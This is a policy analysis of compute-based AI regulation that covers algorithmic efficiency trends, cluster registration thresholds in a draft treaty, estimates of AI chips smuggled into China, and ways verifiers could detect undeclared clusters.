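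Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, sets the 8-month halving time beside a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and a figure of about 3× a year from a study of prices. The last figure doesn't directly confirm the other two, because it is based on the falling price of using models rather than the compute needed to train them. MIRI and the Rosetta Stone team both rely on Epoch AI's figures for training compute, so errors in that database would affect both.

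Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review is a g of about 10 once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence shoddy and says his number might change from day to day. It is still reasonable to plan with a central value of 10, as long as the plan also works at 3 and at 50.

### Whether small training runs benefit as much

The formula C(t) = C0 / g^t assumes that g is the same for every capability and run size. The Rosetta Stone team made this assumption because they had too little data to test it. Gundlach and colleagues tested it on models small enough to train many times. They treated the saving from a new method as a function of compute, f(C), where training with the new method on C/f(C) operations gives the same performance as the old method on C. Runs of every size save the same proportion of compute if f is constant, but larger runs save a larger proportion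 if f rises with C.

In experiments that changed one component of a small transformer at a time, most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements since the LSTM together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, well short of the 21.7 if their separate effects had multiplied.

The team then trained LSTMs, transformers with older components and modern transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The two kinds of transformer improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the newer components helped about equally at every size. The LSTMs improved more slowly. They needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

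Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical compute budget in 2023. They estimate that all the improvements since 2012 cut the compute needed at that size by a factor of about 3,360. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction 3.7. Together, these two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total factor was only about 20. Over the 11 years, g was therefore about 2.1 for the larger run and 1.3 for the smaller, and the smaller run's rate is slower than the improvement in chips. They conclude that developers with large budgets have gained far more from better methods than those with small ones.

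Small hidden clusters could still be a concern despite this, because the small runs in the study are tiny by a regulator's standards. Sixteen H100s, the most that the treaty draft would leave unregistered, perform 10^16 operations in under two seconds and 1.3 × 10^22 in about 24 days. Even a cluster of that size can therefore complete the kind of run for which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a thousands-fold saving in compute.

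The study also explains earlier falls in compute better than recent ones. Transformers and the Chinchilla correction were already standard by 2023, so neither can account for much of the fall that MIRI measured between 2023 and 2025. Most of that fall must have come from things the experiments did not cover, such as better data, distillation, post-training and reasoning. Epoch AI makes a similar point about the past year, in which capabilities rose without much growth in training compute. It is an open question whether these newer gains also depend on scale, though distillation, at least, was developed to improve small models.

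Gundlach and colleagues also point out that the measured rate of efficiency growth depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train ever-larger transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency seems to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because LSTMs fall further behind at each new scale. There is no growth compared with ordinary transformers, since the design cuts compute by a factor of about two at any size. A high historical g can therefore reflect a weak baseline, and a regulator can't infer from it how quickly the compute requirement will fall for a capability that a modern model reaches for the first time today.

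All of this depends on a long extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and under 10^17 for the LSTMs, so a small error in a slope would become a large error at 10^22. Still, Ho and Besiroglu's team gave a similar warning in 2024, when they found no compelling evidence that developers could train extremely small models to match much larger ones. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scale dependence gives some reason to think that point is distant, but much less reason to disregard a cluster of several hundred H100s.

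Regulation could lower g. If a method pays off only in large runs, researchers may overlook it in small tests, so a cap on large runs would slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use. Barnett doesn't count on that effect. He expects that governments wanting to delay AI development by more than a few months would also have to restrict some research, since a widely known method can't be withdrawn. AI systems that do research could raise g. Ho expects a shortage of compute to limit that acceleration, but he still gives roughly a 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency by a factor of 100,000 in one year.

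### Cheaper capabilities and an expensive frontier

More efficient methods also benefit the developers with the largest clusters. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of rising efficiency. The "access effect" is that more people can reach a given level of performance because it costs less. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys better performance, so those with the most money move further ahead.

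They illustrate this with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, whose budgets stay constant. As methods and chips improve, the large investor is the first to reach a new capability, then the company can afford it, and eventually so can the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that the other two cannot afford.

Suppose a leading developer trains with 10^26 FLOP, a smaller rival trains with 10^24, and g is 10 for both. After two years, the rival can match the leader's original model with the same budget. If the leader has also kept its budget the same, its new model is as good as one that would have taken 10^28 FLOP with the old methods, and it still uses 100 times as much compute as the rival. In practice, leaders have increased their compute, and Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of about 4.1 times a year for notable models. At that pace,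 the leader would be using about 1,700 times as much compute as a rival with a fixed budget after the same two years.

Leaders may also have better methods than everyone else. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect such secrets to spread through leaks, staff who change employers and rivals who make the same discovery. Until the secrets spread, g is lower for outsiders than for the company that made the advance.

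The leading developers' advantage can shrink when better performance stops being useful. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute now gives the leader almost no advantage, and anyone can catch up. If a dangerous capability has such a ceiling, smaller developers will eventually match the leaders at it, however far behind they are in other respects.

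Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to encounter most dangerous capabilities first, which gives governments time to prepare before others can train similar models. Some specialised models are an exception because they need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. For a general-purpose model, how much time governments have depends on g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need about four years to catch up at g = 3, two years at g = 10 and just over one year at g = 60. If the leader publishes the model's parameters, or a thief copies them, anyone who obtains them has the capability immediately.

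## What happens to unregistered compute when the threshold is lowered

The fear that better methods will lead to hidden training clusters rests on a chain of claims, and each of them could fail separately:

1. The rule targets a particular dangerous capability.
2. The compute needed to train a model with that capability falls every year.
3. A fixed threshold therefore misses the capability sooner or later, so the authority must lower it.
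4. A lower threshold covers many more clusters, most of them small.
5. Small operators are harder to find and less able to comply.
6. Undeclared compute therefore grows.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. An authority that wants to detect training to a given level of capability must therefore expand its monitoring over time or monitor broadly from the start.

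When an authority lowers a cluster threshold, the total amount of unregistered compute normally shrinks because some owners comply. However, the amount of undeclared compute, meaning chips that owners should have registered and haven't, may plausibly grow.

### Whether the rule must follow a fixed capability

The treaty drafters want to prevent models above a fixed level of danger. The EU's AI Act instead defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler interpret this as a moving standard, under which the EU's compute threshold for training runs should move with the frontier. A law could make the adjustment automatic by setting the threshold at the compute used in the largest run so far, or at a tenth of it.

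A threshold tied to the frontier covers a handful of developers and needs no register of small clusters. It also directs attention to the largest investors, whom Pilz and colleagues expect to encounter new dangers first. Their argument extends one about training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020). Pilz and colleagues add that leading developers could use their better models for defence, for example to find software vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models exploit them. They concede that this may not work in biotechnology, where attackers may keep the advantage even over defenders with better models.

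A threshold that rises with the largest training runs stops covering older dangerous capabilities. If those runs grow by a factor of 4.1 a year and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, then after two years the threshold has risen about 17-fold and the requirement has fallen ninefold. A developer can then reproduce a model that was once exactly at the threshold with about 1/150 of the compute that would bring it under the rule. The rule gives governments some time between a capability's first appearance and its spread, but it doesn't help them after that.

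Heim and Koessler give another reason to doubt that the threshold must fall as fast as methods improve. Regulators care about harm, and the harm a given capability can do changes over time. Defenders may learn to cope with it, institutions may become more resilient, or fewer people may want to misuse it. Progress in methods therefore sets only an upper limit on how fast the threshold must fall. The threshold might even rise, especially if regulators set it low out of caution and then find the models it covers are harmless.

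This reply requires the regulator to make a difficult judgement about whether society has adapted. If the regulator wrongly concludes that it has, dangerous models will fall outside the rule. Adaptation to one danger, such as automated hacking, is also little evidence of adaptation to another, such as help with a pathogen. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a regulator who raises the threshold merely to reduce paperwork accepts more risk for society. Targeting a fixed capability is therefore a choice, and the case for it is strongest where the harm would be catastrophic and there is no known defence.

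### How fast 80 chips become 16

Barnett's August 2026 analysis separates two problems that follow from more efficient training. On monitored clusters, a developer may become able to train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than the run threshold, and the authority must then lower that threshold. On small, unmonitored clusters, such training may become possible for the first time, and the remedy is to lower the cluster threshold. This is much harder than lowering the run threshold, which changes what inspectors look for at sites they already know, because it requires the authority to deal with owners it has had no contact with.

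The second problem can arrive quickly. At 40% utilisation, 80 H100s need a year to perform 10^24 operations. Suppose that a capability takes a run of that size today and that its requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, the number of H100s that can reach it in a year is:

chips needed = 80 / g^t

The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100e unregistered. If training methods become g times more efficient each year, a 16 H100e cluster will match 80 H100e running today's methods when g^t = 80/16 = 5, which is after ln 5 / ln g years.

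| g | H100s needed after 1 year | H100s needed after 2 years | Time until 16 H100s are enough | Time until one H100 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 9 | 1.5 years | 4 years |
| 6 | 13 | 2 | 0.9 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 8 | under 1 | 0.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 60 | 1 | under 1 | 0.4 years | 1.1 years |

The treaty drafters' own hardware assumptions leave less time. They expect 16 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, so 32 could do it in one. The compute requirement then only has to halve before 16 chips can finish in a year, which takes under eight months at g = 3 and two months at g = 60.

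But the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP includes a safety margin. If the dangerous capability first appears in a run of 10^26 FLOP, the run initially needs 8,000 H100s, and that number must fall 500-fold to reach 16. That takes 5.7 years at g = 3, 3.5 years at g = 6 and 1.5 years at g = 60. Raising the danger point from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP lengthens the time almost fourfold, about as much as raising g from 3 to 60 shortens it. To predict how long a cluster threshold will last, a government therefore needs an estimate of the compute at which danger begins as much as it needs an estimate of g, and it has no good estimate of either.

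Restricting research into more efficient training could slow the fall itself. If restrictions cut g from 10 to 3, the 16-chip limit would last about 18 months instead of eight. At g = 1.5, it would last four years. Barnett would aim the restrictions at work that raises general capabilities and enforce them partly by keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly. Few people can advance the frontier, so a rival might notice if a state recruited many of them for a secret programme.

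The drawbacks are serious. Researchers would lose some of their freedom to work and publish. Methods that make training cheaper usually do so for harmless models too, so users of those models would also lose out. Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and that a state unwilling to open its military data centres may be equally unwilling to open its classified research. Interviewing people would also be much less useful if AI systems did the research.

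Another response is to keep the number in the law but change the unit to "effective compute", which measures how much compute a model's performance would have taken with older methods. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and tenfold better methods would count as 10^25, so a threshold in this unit would keep up with progress by definition. Heim and Koessler nevertheless advise regulators against it. Nobody has agreed which performance test to use or when in development to apply it. A developer can measure effective compute only after training the model, and outsiders checking the figure might need to see the company's methods. The authority could also no longer predict from simple arithmetic whether a planned run falls under the rule.

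### How many clusters a lower threshold adds

Whether a lower threshold covers many more clusters depends on how many clusters there are of each size, which nobody has counted. For quantities of this kind, such as the populations of cities, the number of items above size n is often proportional to 1/n. If clusters follow this pattern, a tenfold cut in the threshold would cover ten times as many of them.

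The number of chips grows much more slowly. Under the 1/n rule, for every cluster of 100,000 chips there are about ten of 10,000 and a hundred of 1,000, so each tenfold step down in size adds roughly the same number of chips. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical world in which the largest cluster has 200,000 chips, the second largest half as many, the third a third as many, and so on down to clusters of 16 chips.

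| Cluster threshold (chips) | Clusters covered | Share of chips covered |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 29% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 52% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 75% |
| 16 | 12,500 | 100% |

The 100 largest clusters, fewer than 1% of all clusters, hold over half the chips. Lowering the threshold from 200 chips to 16 adds 11,500 clusters but only a quarter of the chips.

The best public data cannot confirm the pattern because it does not count clusters as small as 80 or 16 chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems, an estimated 10–20% of world capacity, found through company announcements, published rankings and web searches. The largest, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips in March 2025. The dataset excludes any system with less than 1% of the leader's performance when it began operating, which in early 2025 meant roughly 2,000 H100s.

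The 1/n rule is therefore an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the number of clusters varied with the square root of 1/n, a tenfold cut in the threshold would bring in only about three times as many clusters. If it varied as 1/n^1.5, the same cut would bring in about 32 times as many, and small clusters would hold most of the chips. The rule is also likely to fail below eight chips, where the typical unit is a workstation rather than a data-centre server.

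Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The remaining 29% includes other large owners such as xAI. So an authority could probably register most of the world's AI chips by reaching agreement with a few dozen companies, although the chips would be spread across many more sites, since one company can have hundreds of buildings.

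Whether that is enough depends on the register's purpose. Barnett accepts that a few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power but argues that a ban can fail because of the absolute quantity outside them. Sixteen H100s are less than a millionth of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. A register that covered 99% of that stock would miss 200,000 H100e, enough for 2,500 clusters of 80 chips. That coverage is excellent for a government that wants to know what the AI industry is doing, but it may be of little use to one that must prevent every run above a certain size.

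Scher and Thiergart consider a favourable future in which verifiers need to watch only the world's 50 largest data centres. In the invented world above, those sites would hold 45% of the chips. They think verifiers will more likely have to monitor much more than that, especially as time passes.

### Whether small operators can comply

Inspectors have to visit each site, so the work of checking a register depends on the number of clusters rather than their total compute. Visiting every cluster in the invented world once a year would take 100 visits at a threshold of 2,000 chips and 12,500 at a threshold of 16. A lower threshold also covers smaller operators, which have fewer staff to handle compliance. A company with 100,000 chips can employ a compliance department, but a laboratory with 20 may have to give the job to a doctoral student.

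Better methods create what Heim and Koessler call a regulatory dilemma. They are a reason to lower the threshold, because less compute now produces the same capability, but also a reason to raise it, because otherwise the rule comes to burden start-ups and academics, and the regulator has to supervise them all.

*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an American agency to approve frontier models much as aviation regulators approve aircraft, runs into the same difficulty. It rates two obstacles to the scheme, undeclared training above the threshold and an excessive number of firms, as "shallow", mainly because few data centres can handle frontier training and few firms can pay for it. It rates the decay of the compute threshold as "deep". But if the agency has to follow a fixed capability down to clusters of a few dozen chips, neither of the first two obstacles stays shallow.

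The proposal cites a 2024 projection by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Training a model with the capabilities implied by the American threshold of 10^26 operations then cost over $150 million, and he projected that the cost would fall to $1 million by 2028 and to under $100,000 before 2030. Such forecasts are rough and this one is two years old, but most later estimates of algorithmic progress suggest a faster fall.

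*Certified Safe* suggests a tiered system in which operators just above the lowest threshold would only file a report, while the largest projects would go through the full approval process. The claim that small operators cannot comply is much weaker when they only have to file a one-page form. However, the authority would learn little about small clusters beyond their existence. As methods improve, dangerous capabilities would also come within reach of clusters in the lower tiers, and eventually those that only file a form, unless the authority kept moving the boundaries. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar range in how intrusive monitoring can be. Security cameras are fairly unobtrusive, while repeating part of an operator's work to check what it was doing can be very invasive.

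Regulating by the size of the developer would spare small operators. California and New York already reserve their heaviest duties for developers with revenues above $500 million, since large companies can bear the cost and are easy to find. But 80 H100s cost about $2.5 million at 2025 prices, which a firm with 1/200 of the $500 million cutoff takes in each year. A revenue test could also miss a state programme, which may have no revenue. A size test protects competition and works well while only the richest developers can reach the capability, but a lower threshold would be needed once smaller developers can reach it too, and a size test would exempt them.

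Barnett would rather reduce the number of small clusters. He suggests that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and promote remote access through cloud companies, which would keep the chips in large, trackable data centres. Scher and Thiergart propose a gentler version, in which universities and start-ups get tax incentives or other help if they move their chips into such centres. Either policy would leave fewer small clusters to register when the threshold falls, because more chips would already be in registered data centres. But users would give up physical control of their machines and depend more on the handful of companies that already own most of the world's AI compute. This approach also does little about the small clusters that people own now.

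### Three kinds of growth

Undeclared compute can grow because the rule changes, because owners change their behaviour or because there are more chips. It is impossible to tell from the total alone which of these has happened.

Lowering the threshold can increase the number of undeclared chips even if no one acquires more. Suppose the authority in the invented world lowers its cluster threshold from 160 chips to 16. The rule now covers 11,250 more clusters, which hold about 460,000 chips in total. If the change takes effect at once, all these chips immediately become undeclared. If owners then register 90% of them, about 46,000 remain undeclared.

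| Chips in clusters of 16 to 160 | Lawfully unregistered | Undeclared | Registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 460,000 | 0 | 0 |
| On the first day | 0 | 460,000 | 0 |
| After 90% have registered | 0 | 46,000 | 414,000 |

Undeclared compute has risen from zero to 46,000 chips, but unregistered compute in this range has fallen by nine-tenths, so the authority knows far more than it did. A newspaper could truthfully report either figure, so an authority that publishes such counts should give them under both the old and new thresholds. A grace period changes the first-day figures, because owners are not in breach until it ends, but not the final row.

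Owners who avoid the rule add to the problem. Some will keep fewer chips than the threshold, which is lawful. Owners just above it will be most tempted to do this, and under the 1/n rule ten times as many clusters lie within a given percentage of a 16-chip threshold as of a 160-chip one. Others will fail to register. No data yet show how many would do either, since no authority has ever lowered a cluster threshold.

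Large companies can be dishonest too. *Certified Safe* cites Volkswagen, which equipped 11 million vehicles to produce lower emissions in laboratory tests than on the road. Barnett warns that a government that expects a ban could stockpile chips beforehand to keep some capacity outside it. Publishing a timetable of future threshold cuts would help honest owners prepare, but it would give dishonest owners the same notice.

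Physical growth is the easiest kind to measure at the largest data centres. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Most of that growth is at sites nobody could overlook, so it mainly adds compute that an authority could easily register. It can also hide growth elsewhere if only shares are compared. The share of compute outside the five largest owners fell from 37% to 29% in less than two years, but the amount almost certainly grew, since that only required the world's stock to rise by more than 28%. Barnett likewise notes that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, even though most chips remain in the United States.

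Better chips also push small owners over a fixed threshold. Pilz and colleagues estimate that 16-bit speed improves by a factor of 1.38 a year for AI chips in general and 1.6 for the chips in leading systems. A server with eight of the newest chips would go from 8 H100e to 16, the treaty draft's limit, in about 2.2 years at the first rate or 1.5 years at the second. The H100 came into wide use in 2023, so a single current server has probably reached that limit already. A university that replaces one worn-out server with a new one could have to register without owning any more chips than before.

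A threshold measured in computing power thus allows fewer machines as hardware improves, but it does not adjust for better methods. At g = 3 and a hardware improvement of a factor of 1.38 a year, the 80 H100s of the earlier example become 19 of the newest chips after one year and five after two. The hardware part of that fall happens without any change to the threshold, but the authority must lower the threshold to match the rest.

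### When one chip is enough

The cuts to the threshold end when a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model, which is when Barnett expects compute-based rules to fail. To keep up, the authority would have to register gaming computers in private homes. Scher and Thiergart foresee serious privacy problems well before then if ordinary consumer hardware becomes useful for large training runs.

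A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need only a year on a single H100 after about eight years at g = 3, four years at g = 10 or two years at g = 60. A consumer chip would reach that point somewhat later because it is slower and has less memory. These dates assume that methods keep improving at a constant rate while the requirement falls 8,000-fold. No study has established that for a modern model, so the dates are better treated as a warning about g = 60 than as a forecast.

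Barnett's argument for acting early doesn't depend on the dates. He sorts the ways governments could lose control by how easily they could recover. He calls a state's refusal of inspections reversible, because the state can change its mind. Finding chips that have already spread is difficult, and undoing algorithmic progress is almost impossible. The dangers also compound, because each algorithmic improvement makes every chip already missing from the records more useful.

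He concedes that nobody knows how much spread of hardware would be too much, or how to recognise the point of no return before passing it. He therefore concludes that governments should be cautious and act now. The inference is sound for measures that impose little burden and are hard to take later, such as recording who buys new chips. It is less persuasive for a very low cluster threshold, because a government that has kept good sales records can still lower the threshold later, and waiting avoids turning thousands of small owners into offenders in the meantime.

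## How much compute is off the records, and how undeclared clusters are found

Without an official register of clusters, nobody can count the undeclared ones directly. The closest thing to a measurement is researchers' attempts to estimate how many export-restricted AI chips have reached China. The United States began restricting exports of all advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but many have arrived there anyway.

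### The chips that reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

Every smuggled chip has to leave legitimate trade and then reach a buyer in China, so the researchers estimated the total at each of those points. For the export estimate, they used indictments and investigative journalism to compile alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts they knew had failed. These cases add up to about 282,000 H100e. That figure may be too high, because courts have yet to test many of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. But it also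 omits smuggling that investigators and journalists missed. The researchers assume that about a quarter of the smuggling came to light, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. They based this on detection rates for other hidden offences, which are about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud.

In simplified form, the correction is:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China / share of smuggling detected

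Epoch AI discounts the two largest cases individually and then takes about a fifth off everything for inaccurate reporting. At the midpoints of its ranges, about 150,000 of the 282,000 H100e remain. The total then depends on the detection rate:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

The full simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, gives a median of 530,000 for the export end and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range evidently comes from not knowing the detection rate. A footnote puts the upper limit of the rate at 60% instead of 80%, but this would only raise the lowest total in the table to 250,000.

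Epoch AI thinks investigators detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other kinds of smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That reasoning is reasonable for companies that moved thousands of chips, but it applies poorly to someone who bought a single server once, so the estimate is least reliable for the smallest clusters.

To estimate smuggling from the Chinese end, the researchers multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold. They estimated that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and that the typical seller sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. They then scaled the result up by assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom a reporter could find. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The evidence on volumes is thin. *The Wall Street Journal* counted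 more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, while *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11.

The final figure is a weighted average of the two estimates, with more weight on the one from the export end. Its lower limit of 290,000 is higher than that of either estimate alone. Averaging narrows a range like this when the errors are at least partly independent, but here the errors are partly shared, because several cases appear on both lists and both estimates rely on much the same journalism. The true range is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published one.

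Two cases also make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In the larger one, which accounts for about 141,000 H100e, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million of servers reached China, though other passages suggest at least half of the $2.5 billion did. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the gap of 50,000 processors as 111,000 H100e of alleged diversion, but its simulation includes outcomes ranging from none of them reaching China to all of them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling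 Case*.

Earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the figure for 2024 alone at 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100e. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI used the think tank's method for the Chinese side of its estimate.

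The smuggling trade appears to be growing. The central estimates rise from 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. Computing power grows faster, roughly tripling, because more of the later chips were new models. Tighter rules caused part of the increase. In April 2025 the United States also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, which made smuggling more rewarding. Epoch AI doesn't predict whether the growth will continue, since the controls have formally loosened and investigators have broken up several large operations.

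Counts of documented transactions are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. Together these come to less than 1% of the value in the Supermicro indictment. The larger estimate could still be right, because C4ADS counted only chips named in the available documents and says the true volume is almost certainly higher. It also reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, but that figure covers everything the company imported, whether or not any of it was diverted.

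Prosecutors keep bringing new chip-smuggling cases. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice Departments said they had charged 17 people in six investigations over billions of dollars' worth of chips. One California case involves more than $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. In Taiwan, prosecutors allege that a network sent 74 servers to China and tried to send 56 more, which the coast guard seized. Adding these figures could count some chips twice, because different cases may involve the same trade.

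### Whose records the chips are missing from

Chinese authorities may know where many of the chips missing from American records are, and selling those chips is legal in China. C4ADS found 56 chips in Chinese procurement contracts, and Reuters found restricted chips in 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers*.

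Even military buyers leave such traces. Thubron reports in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* that the business-intelligence firm WireScreen reviewed about 3,800 public documents and found some 500 instances in which Chinese military units sought Nvidia products between 2019 and 2025. Not every attempt succeeded, and many were for a single server with eight chips. When a buyer publishes a tender, the document can reveal a purchase far too small for a satellite to detect.

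The figure of 660,000 H100e is therefore a poor estimate of how much compute is hidden from everyone. Some of these chips may be in large data centres that foreign analysts already know about. If China joined a treaty and declared all its chips, they would be registered without anyone having to search for them.

Smuggling would still make a Chinese declaration harder to check. A verifier could subtract the chips China declares from the estimated number it has received, but the estimate for smuggled chips alone spans a range of 1.3 million H100e. If the declaration were 300,000 H100e below the expected total, the verifier couldn't tell from the totals whether China was hiding chips or smugglers had delivered fewer than the median estimate.

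### What a verifier has to rule out

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, says a verifier must confirm both that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared use could take place on a declared cluster or a hidden one, and a hidden cluster could stand alone or sit inside a known data centre. A violator will choose whichever check is easiest to pass, so a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Thorough inspection of declared sites therefore achieves little if a hidden site would go unnoticed.

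The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification:

1. security features inside the chips, which could log what each chip does;
2. network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange so that a verifier can compare it with the declared work;
3. sensors that measure quantities such as power use, together with trusted computers that repeat part of the declared work;
4. programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
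5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence.

In principle, each layer could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully, and using several would guard against the failure of any one. The first three still need substantial research, and Baker and colleagues expect that violators could evade them until then. The last three rely on people and could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. The paper treats satellite images and public information as supplements because they are less robust.

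Network taps and power sensors sit at sites the verifier already knows, so they can help show that declared chips are still there but can't reveal an undeclared building. To find hidden clusters, a verifier depends mainly on people, intelligence and some way of following chips after they leave the factory.

Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to operations that use thousands of chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller ones. They expect verification to allow time to develop defences, rather than keep a fixed capability out of reach indefinitely. The scheme wasn't designed to find clusters of 16 chips, and nothing in it suggests that it could do so reliably.

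### How the signs fade with size

xAI's Colossus, the largest system in the survey by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, needs about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts a chip. The table uses that ratio to estimate the power other clusters need. The comparison with homes uses Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 5,500 American homes for 6 megawatts, and the cost assumes the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

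| Chips | Power | Equivalent in American homes | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 750 MW | 690,000 | $15.6 billion |
| 5,000 | 7.5 MW | 6,900 | $156 million |
| 80 | 120 kW | 110 | $2.5 million |
| 16 | 24 kW | 22 | $500,000 |

A cluster of 500,000 chips uses as much power as all the homes in a large city. It needs substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, and it gives off heat that infrared sensors can detect. Its owner must also raise billions of dollars, which normally leaves traces in company accounts, loan agreements and suppliers' order books.

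At 5,000 chips, these signs become ambiguous. Scher and Thiergart think such a cluster draws too little power for its demand to be a useful clue, and they expect that a state could hide one if it had the chips. They cite estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts and that more than 80% of data-centre power goes to work unrelated to AI. A building of about the right size is therefore most likely an ordinary data centre. Cooling equipment might reveal AI chips, but some H100s are air-cooled, like ordinary servers.

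Power and heat are useless as evidence of a 16-chip cluster, because an office building can supply the 24 kilowatts it needs without a new grid connection. The $500,000 purchase may still appear in a company's accounts, but an auditor would need a reason to look for it.

The power needed for a given capability also falls every year. Chips' computation per watt rises about 1.6-fold each year, according to Scher and Thiergart. If training methods also become three times as efficient each year, the power needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 4.8 a year. A 10^26 FLOP training run on 8,000 H100s takes a year and draws about 12 megawatts. Two years later, the same capability would need about half a megawatt. A power company or satellite analyst who could find the 12-megawatt cluster would have little chance of finding one that small.

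Whistleblowers are also less likely at a small site, because whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Hundreds or thousands of people build and run a site with 500,000 chips, while one person can look after two servers. A state that spread a large programme over many small sites would still need many people, so the chance of detection through whistleblowers and interviews depends more on the programme's total size than on the size of each cluster.

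### Following chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers should track chips and not rely on finding data centres. They argue that power is a weak clue and that chips are closer to what an AI agreement regulates. A rule that made states declare every data centre above 5 megawatts would expose government networks and other sensitive sites that contain no AI chips, and inspectors who went there would have to look for chips anyway. Chips are also easier to track because fewer than 20 plants make the ones that matter. Scher and Thiergart would still watch data centre construction, and they think this may be enough for domestic regulation, where the state is not expected to be hiding chips.

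Tracking starts with an inventory. Owners declare the chips they have, inspectors count them, and factories report each new one. Afterwards, cameras, repeat visits or devices in the chips show whether the chips have moved. The Megaspeed case involved a crude version of this check, comparing import records with the number of chips at the company's sites. The number at the sites was lower, which gave investigators a discrepancy to look into. Diversion could explain it, but so could storage, a legitimate resale or a mistake in the count.

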